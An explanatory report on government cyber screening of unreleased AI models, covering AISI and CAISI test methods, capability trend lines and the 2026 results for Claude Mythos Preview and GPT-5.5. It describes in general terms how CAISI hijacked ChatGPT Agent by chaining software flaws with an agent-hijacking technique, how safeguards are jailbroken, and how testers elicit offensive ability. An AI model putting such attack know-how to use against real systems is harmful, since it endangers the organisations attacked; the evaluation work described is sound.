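# Government cybersecurity screening of unreleased AI models, and the growing concern about their hacking ability

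## What cyber screening of unreleased AI models is

Cyber screening means testing a new AI model for hacking ability, usually before its developer releases it. A test before release is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The models are large language models, general-purpose systems that write text and code and can operate a computer when connected to software tools. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do most of the work described here. The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department.

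AISI does not approve or ban models, as the British newspaper Eastern Eye explained, but passes its findings to the developers. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science of testing as too young to certify any system as safe. A screening produces only a record of which attacks a model carried out, how often, and under what conditions.

### How an attack on a network proceeds

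An attack on an organisation's network is a chain of steps, and an attacker who fails at one may get no further. In *Common cyber attacks* (2016), the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, simplifies the chain to four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect.

During the survey, the attacker collects available information about the target's staff, equipment and software, and scans its network for weaknesses. Delivery means getting into a position to use a weakness, for instance by sending an employee a malicious email or reaching a service that faces the internet. In the breach, the attacker exploits the weakness and gains some unauthorised access. The weakness may be a flaw in software, a legitimate feature open to misuse, or a user's mistake such as an obvious password. Once a software maker has issued a fix, a flaw is useful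 only against organisations that have not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so even organisations that install every fix are exposed to it. In 2016 the NCSC reported that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds.

A breach often gives the attacker only one employee's account on one machine. The attacker then tries to gain more privileges, ideally an administrator's, and uses them to map the network and take over other machines while avoiding the monitoring systems. Only then can the attacker copy the targeted documents, divert payments, or shut down systems. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a public catalogue, divides attackers' methods more finely into 14 categories, with separate ones for gaining privileges and for moving between machines.

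A model could help at any of these stages, and by early 2025 attackers had tried using AI at most of them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. Attackers had used AI to research published flaws and the personnel of target organisations, to make fraudulent emails more persuasive, to add functions to malicious code, and to pick sensitive documents out of large stores.

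The Google DeepMind team argues that AI help matters most at the stages of an attack that demand the most time and expertise. Discovering a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, which has kept the more complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. A model that does this work opens such attacks to many more people, while one that speeds up an already easy stage changes little. The evidence that AI provides real help is also strongest for finding flaws, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. Many tests concentrate on finding flaws for these reasons, although Rodriguez and colleagues warned that evaluators were neglecting reconnaissance and the evasion of detection.

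### Capability, uplift and safeguards

"This model can hack" may mean three things. It may be about capability, which is what the model does by itself when someone gives it a goal and a set of tools. It may be about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with what was already available, such as a search engine. Or it may be about safeguards, which is whether the product that customers can buy would give an attacker that help despite its refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules.

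AI companies build the distinction between capability and uplift into their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that members' policies mostly set variations on two danger thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can run a whole attack without human intervention. The companies have not agreed on what "significantly" means.

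Measuring uplift requires an experiment with people. AISI commissioned one from RAND, a US research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The exercises included three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference there.

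The trial also did not separate uplift from the effect of safeguards. Half of the participants who had AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. The result therefore describes what novices gained from those products with their safeguards on. It is weak evidence of what they would have gained from the same models without safeguards, and weaker evidence about later models. By the time RAND published the results in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already completed a simulated attack on a corporate network by itself. A novice using such a model may need to supply little beyond a target, so a trial of people asking for advice could miss most of the danger.

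Safeguards need separate tests, in which experts look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should block. Protection has improved unevenly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request. Testers still found weaknesses in every system they tested. This suggests that safeguards make misuse harder, sometimes much harder, but don't prevent it. They offer even less protection for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and the developer cannot enforce the safeguards.

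### Why governments test before release

Developers already run their own cyber tests. The most obvious reason for a government to repeat them is that a company judging its own product has a conflict of interest. Developers set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. AISI listed independent verification of developers' claims among the main benefits of outside testing, along with feedback that developers can use to strengthen their safeguards.

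Governments also know things that developers do not. To judge whether a skill matters, a tester has to know which attackers want it, what currently holds them back, and which systems they could damage. Much of that information is secret, but state testers can use it in their evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers, which the US government extended in May 2026, allow testing in classified settings.

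Governments also screen models to get early warning. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute tracks cyber ability to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the NCSC that advise businesses. Defenders need the time because an organisation that learns that models can exploit a certain kind of weakness still has to find that weakness in its own systems, fix it and check that nothing else has broken.

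Fewer options remain once a model is released. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot stop other developers from reaching the same level, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, a warning from a pre-release test gives defenders some months before anyone can download a similar model.

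Hacking ability is also useful to defenders, who must find a flaw before they can fix it. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in 2026 when teams from nine British government organisations used frontier models to search the government's publicly available code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including weaknesses that would have let an outsider run commands on a government system. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

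The price excludes the cost of the staff who checked the results, and some of the findings were weaknesses that officials already knew about and had contained. Checking was the hard part because the models produced candidates far faster than people could validate them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the usual repair process. Attackers don't have to wait for those steps. The same skill can therefore help either side, depending largely on who gets to use it first, which is as much a reason to give defenders early access as to restrict a model.

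### One screening from start to finish

A screening begins with an agreement that gives the testers access. Because the model is a commercial secret and the test results may be dangerous, AISI restricts each screening to named staff and uses code names for the developer and the test. It also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log what the testers do, since the tests lose their value if their contents leak. Time is short, so AISI writes its experiments, scoring rules and a draft of the report before it receives the model.

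The developer then supplies the model, preferably in both the version it plans to release and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* noted in May 2026 that developers also frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers ask for these versions because a model that refuses to attack a server scores zero, just like one that does not know how, so refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Attackers who later find a jailbreak will have access to that hidden capability. Testers also need to know what a model can do without its safeguards before they can judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

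Testing proceeds in tiers. Under the scheme AISI was piloting in 2024, quick automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including the write-up. If a result was worrying, another week or two of manual testing followed. A large jump in ability led to several weeks of expert probing, possibly with an uplift study.

Much of the automated testing consists of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable server, and the model must break in and return it. The model works as an agent, repeatedly issuing a command, reading the output and choosing its next command. AISI researcher Mahmoud Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute adopted CTFs early because a computer can grade them by comparing two strings. He also acknowledged their faults. Solutions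 to public CTFs circulate online, and a model may have seen them in training, so AISI commissions private ones. The score is all or nothing, so testers also read the logs to see how far a failed attempt got. A typical CTF has only a handful of Linux machines that can all see one another, with no false trails and nobody monitoring them.

A cyber range is a more realistic test in which the model must chain many steps into a full attack on a simulated computer network. Ghanem described ranges with several operating systems, firewalls between machines, and clues in one part of the network that make sense only in another. They also include exploration that a real intruder cannot skip but competition organisers leave out because players find it boring. The range AISI calls "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert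 would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside, because AISI reasons that there are many ways to get in and that what follows is more informative. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledged that in the spring of 2026 the ranges also lacked active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. A model that finishes such a range can probably take over a small, badly defended network once someone has let it in, but the result doesn't show whether it could do the same to a bank.

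Neither kind of test means much without elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They rewrite the instructions, supply hacking tools, let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another's work. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, these methods can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the computing power in training. Testers who skip elicitation may underestimate what a patient attacker could get the model to do. But they overestimate the model if they tune their set-up on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

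The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. Testers limit each attempt to a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, which almost anyone could afford.

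A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something. The model may have run out of tokens, since about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only in attempts that used more than 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, treats any score as a lower bound if the success rate was still rising when the test stopped. A model may also fail by chance. If it succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, it will usually fail a single trial, but it has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Or it may fail at a step incidental to the skill being tested. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed a range built around industrial control equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way there, and a later version of the same model finished the range. Failure is more informative when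 testers have raised the token budget until the success rate stops improving and have tried more than one set-up.

Experts also work with the model by hand, helping it past the points where it gets stuck to see how close it was to succeeding. Others test the safeguards of the version meant for release. The developer should get the results early enough to act on them, for example by blocking a particular bypass. Testers may have little time, because the final version of a model may exist only shortly before its launch. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version, though it regarded the degree of similarity needed as an open scientific question.

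## 2023 to early 2026: the first tests and the first trend lines

The British and US governments set up their testing institutes within days of each other in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity. In the first days of November, the British government founded AISI, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within NIST.

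The order already cited hacking as a reason for concern. It defined a category of large general-purpose models that posed a serious risk to security, and one of its three examples was a model that could automatically find and exploit software flaws in many kinds of target. A model belonged in the category even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies training such models had to report the results of their own safety tests to the government.

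The government's own testing relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the US institute in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the institute's new directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The agreements continued after President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

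Both institutes changed their names that year. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, not bias or freedom of speech. The US institute became CAISI in June. Biden's order had made testing part of a much wider programme that included discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, but the new US purpose was narrower. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Cyber tests suited the new purpose at least as well as the old one, and both institutes continued them.

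### The joint tests of late 2024

By then the institutes had tested two models together: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. Each developer received the initial findings before release. The institutes ran separate cyber tests and compared their findings, according to their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

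The British set consisted of 47 capture-the-flag tasks. Experts had written 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from a public competition. Reviewers graded each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, a "practitioner" has three to ten, and an "expert" is a veteran. The scale went up to the level of a well-resourced state, but the set had no tasks that hard.

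The US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Each task comes with the fastest human team's solving time, which ranges from two minutes to about 25 hours.

Each model had ten attempts at each task, and the main scores count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The institutes reasoned that users can often tell whether an attempt has worked and can try again until one does.

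| Task set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tasks, technical non-expert level | 90% | 79% |
| AISI tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 36% or 46% |
| Cybench | 32.5% | 45% |

Both models scored at about the level of a capable beginner. The upgraded Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks (36 per cent), one more than its predecessor. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had solved none. On Cybench, neither Sonnet nor o1 solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

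Help from AISI's experts did not get Sonnet much further on tasks it had failed. On one task rated between practitioner and expert, Sonnet consistently found two of the three flaws but could not exploit the hardest, even with hints. On an easier task, it failed to write a working attack even after the testers gave it the right strategy and part of the code.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved every Cybench task that any of the comparison models solved, plus three more, all cryptography puzzles. Its success rate was 45 per cent, with a margin of error of 8 points either way, against 35 per cent for the next-best model, so its lead was suggestive at most. On the British tasks, o1 did no better than Sonnet.

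The table gives two figures for o1 at apprentice level because the institutes reported 46 per cent in their summary and 36 per cent in their detailed results. Sonnet's score at this level was 36 per cent in the November report and 46 per cent in the December one. These 10-point differences mean little, because the level has only 13 or 14 tasks and one task moves the score by at least 7 points.

The testers listed many caveats. They had access for a limited period and spent far less on running the models than a human expert would have cost, so users with more time and money would probably get better results. The early version of o1 had trouble operating its tools, and the testers had to add ways for it to recover from errors. They ran no automated tests of social engineering or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and very few at practitioner level or above. Sonnet did slightly worse on the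 private tasks than on the public ones, which could mean that its training data included some public solutions, though the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways. In both reports, the testers warned against treating the results as a judgment of whether a model was safe to release.

For o1, the US institute also had cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the logs of the attempts and judge how realistic the tasks were.

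Each Cybench attempt in these tests ended after 100 messages. The US institute calculated that a limit of 50 would have lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than 1 per cent, and suggested that raising the limit above 100 would have only a modest effect. That was a reasonable conclusion for Sonnet, but o1 kept solving more tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off. A year later, the size of the budget for each attempt had become one of the main problems in measuring cyber ability.

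### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Testers can also attack an AI product instead of asking the model to attack something else. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (12 September 2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that CAISI found in it. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

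CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It then got past those protections by combining the conventional software flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The full attack worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

Government testers found a serious problem that the developer had missed, and they needed specialists in both software security and AI to find it. The finding is not direct evidence of how well the model could hack. CAISI had early access to the product but carried out this attack on the released version, so a screening that ended on launch day might have missed the problem.

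The developers' cooperation had deepened since 2024. CyberScoop reported that the companies had given government researchers access to their models, training data and classifiers (the filters that screen requests and answers). From May to August 2025, Britain's AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, meeting with the company about once a week and producing more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work of this kind can be more productive than one-off tests before a launch.

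### From apprentice tasks to an expert task

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, a month after Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that attackers had run largely with its model. The report draws on two years of tests on more than 30 unnamed systems. The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and about 50 per cent of the time by late 2025. During 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. Tasks at that level typically require more than ten years' experience.

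The 14-point gap between the 50 per cent and the 36 per cent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored a year earlier understates the progress, because the two results were scored differently. In the joint test, a model got full credit for a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. The Trends Report averages over all the attempts, so a model that solves a task once in ten tries gets a tenth of the credit.

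The models were much weaker at joining steps together. AISI had built a simulated network with nine flags, each requiring a sequence of actions, and reported results for the first three. Models increasingly captured the easiest of these but rarely the other two, even though they could attempt each flag without capturing the earlier ones first. At the end of 2025, the evidence still suggested that models could carry out many separate parts of an attack but could not yet combine them.

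AISI also measured the effect of elicitation. After two weeks of work on the agent's instructions, tools and structure, the same model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher on a set of practice tasks. The improved agent needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens to reach a 25 per cent success rate as a version AISI had not optimised.

In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology cautioned that the results were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. A score on "apprentice tasks" measures how well a model does exercises suited to an apprentice, not whether it can do an apprentice's job.

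### How to measure a time horizon

Success rates also stop being informative once models solve nearly every task in the set. Testers can add harder tasks, but the new scores are then not comparable with the old ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure that partly avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take minutes.

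METR first collected 170 tasks, most of them in software, and paid professionals to attempt them, recording more than 2,500 hours of work. It defined a task's length as the average time of those who succeeded (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts). The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Models tend to do worse on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success *p* is

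*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *h* and *β* are numbers that the computer chooses, separately for each model, to match the observed results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 100 minutes and the ratio is five, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 20-minute tasks and 20 per cent of the time on 500-minute tasks (over eight hours). Even occasional success on long tasks matters, because an attacker can retry.

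The researchers plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for software tasks between 2019 and early 2025.

AISI adapted the method for its cyber tasks. The Trends Report used the 50 per cent point and experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. By May 2026 AISI had timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, and it reported the 80 per cent point instead. It also limited every attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results for older and newer models would be comparable.

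In a mid-2026 analysis, AISI described its fitting procedure as a penalised logistic fit to token-censored success rates. "Token-censored" means in effect that a success counts only if it came within the token limit, which lets AISI calculate horizons for several limits from the same long attempts. "Penalised" means the fit discourages extreme values of the curve's parameters. Some such penalty is necessary for the best models, because when a model solves nearly every task, there are almost no failures to show where the curve bends down, and an unpenalised fit could put the horizon almost anywhere.

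### Eight months, then 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

AISI put the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. At the slower growth rate, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would reach 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two. A government that had planned around the slower rate would have expected models to reach eight hours, a full working day, in a little over three years, but at the faster rate they would get there in less than two.

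Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of starting point. The Trends Report's line starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month line starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models trained to work through problems step by step. AISI had also called its eight-month estimate an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter all along. The move from the 50 to the 80 per cent point does not explain the change, because in November AISI had found a doubling time of eight months at both.

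Other measurements show a similar pace. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer record. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent analysis of five cyber benchmarks, estimated a doubling time of about five months across five years of models. That result supports the rate but casts some doubt on a recent speedup.

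The same analysis gives reason for caution about the horizons themselves. It found that the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, solved 6-minute cyber tasks half the time. AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour, at least ten times as long. The two studies used different tasks and estimates of human time. Kwa and colleagues had expected this kind of problem and placed more confidence in the slope of their trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon but leaves the slope much the same.

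A model's time horizon also depends on which people's completion times it is measured against. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) recalculated a horizon from a hacking competition and found that it changed with the share of top human teams counted as experts. When METR had people fix real problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

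A subtler objection is that each doubling of the task length a model can handle may not reflect the same gain in ability. The standard method assumes that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as big a step for a model as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models without that assumption. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours.

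Nguyen and Fithian did not test whether cyber tasks behave the same way. If they do, models crossed an easy stretch during 2025, and the rapid growth in horizons in that period somewhat overstates how much the models improved. The objection is weaker for later models, because once horizons passed half an hour, each doubling again represented a real increase in difficulty.

AISI acknowledged that its data were thin. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people had attempted them. The trend was based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them still gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 5.3 and 7.6 times a year. By the time AISI published the 4.7-month figure in May 2026, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already exceeded the trend.

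### What a larger token budget changes

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable but understates what all of them can do. This hardly mattered in 2024 and most of 2025, because the models' performance levelled off early. They lost track of what they had already tried or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly prolonged failed attempts.

This changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each tested older and newer models on private cyber tasks with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Both groups of models improved, but the newer ones improved more. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI gave it a tool that condensed the older parts of its record so it could keep working without losing track of the task.

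*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison. Its cyber data cover 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models received feedback on whether they had succeeded, but not on partial progress. Attackers are in a similar position, since they usually know whether a break-in has worked.

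Extra tokens do not help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it works. The benefit also depends on whether the tokens go to one long attempt or many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget across separate attempts helped less on software tasks, where a model builds on what it has already done to a system, than on stand-alone questions.

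A fixed token limit distorts measurements of long tasks the most. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rises almost in proportion to the time. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore starts to restrict models on tasks that take a person about an hour.

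Larger token budgets greatly increase estimated time horizons. One recent model had an 80 per cent horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the leading models of mid-2026, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is somewhat uncertain because the longest task in the set that AISI described in May 2026 would take an expert 12 hours, so the estimate assumes that the curve keeps the same shape beyond that task.

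The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the gap between old and new models widens as the limit rises. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, since the two trends cover different periods, but it shows how much a published doubling time can depend on the token limit the tester chooses.

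AISI still used the low limit for its trend line because, without it, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Governments need a constant limit to measure how quickly models are improving, but to learn what a determined attacker could do now, they need to test with the highest budget such an attacker would pay for.

For the second question, Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in twenty works, each success costs $200. With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is roughly where an attacker would get the best value. AISI has since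 begun testing models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one at which a failure can count as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

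## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview breaks into a simulated network

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, but Anthropic judged that models had passed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and it wanted the makers of important software to fix their products first.

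Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this purpose. It gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In October 2026 it moved the members into a larger programme that offers vetted security professionals three levels of access.

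### Why Anthropic withheld the model

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a working way to use it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at building exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on flaws in one component of the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 did not gain full control of any.

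This jump was a major factor in the decision. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack as the greatest concern. The model also needed little help. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way to take over a system remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning.

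Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any developer that builds a better programming assistant may also make it better at breaking into software.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws still had no fix, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings, which will let it prove later that it had them in April. The fingerprints do not show how serious the flaws are, so Anthropic relied on professional reviewers to assess severity. They had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic reached its figure of "thousands" of serious flaws by applying that rate to reports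 that no person had reviewed. The 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the reviewers its most serious findings first.

Carlini and colleagues expected models like this one to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools had. They worried that attackers could gain the advantage before then if developers released such models carelessly. Some independent observers agreed, including the software developer Simon Willison, who titled his post on the day of the announcement *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

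### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI had tested the model before the announcement and published its results the same month. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens.

The more important result came from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes about 20 machines across four sections of the network. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. The weaknesses are common in real companies, such as outdated software, badly configured systems and reused passwords, and the difficulty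 lies in finding them and using them in the right order.

AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Most of that lead came from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in the ten attempts, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

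AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers and never finished. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial control systems, since it had little chance to try.

### GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April, and AISI found it about as capable as Mythos Preview on its tests.

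OpenAI published AISI's first results in the GPT-5.5 system card, a document that describes a new model and its tests. AISI had tested a version close to the released model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. It published slightly different results at the end of April and updated them again in May. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the April results. By the May update, Anthropic had also given AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development.

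| Model and date of results | Expert-level tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first results in April | 73% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, end of April | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, system card | 66.7% | 1 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, end of April | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
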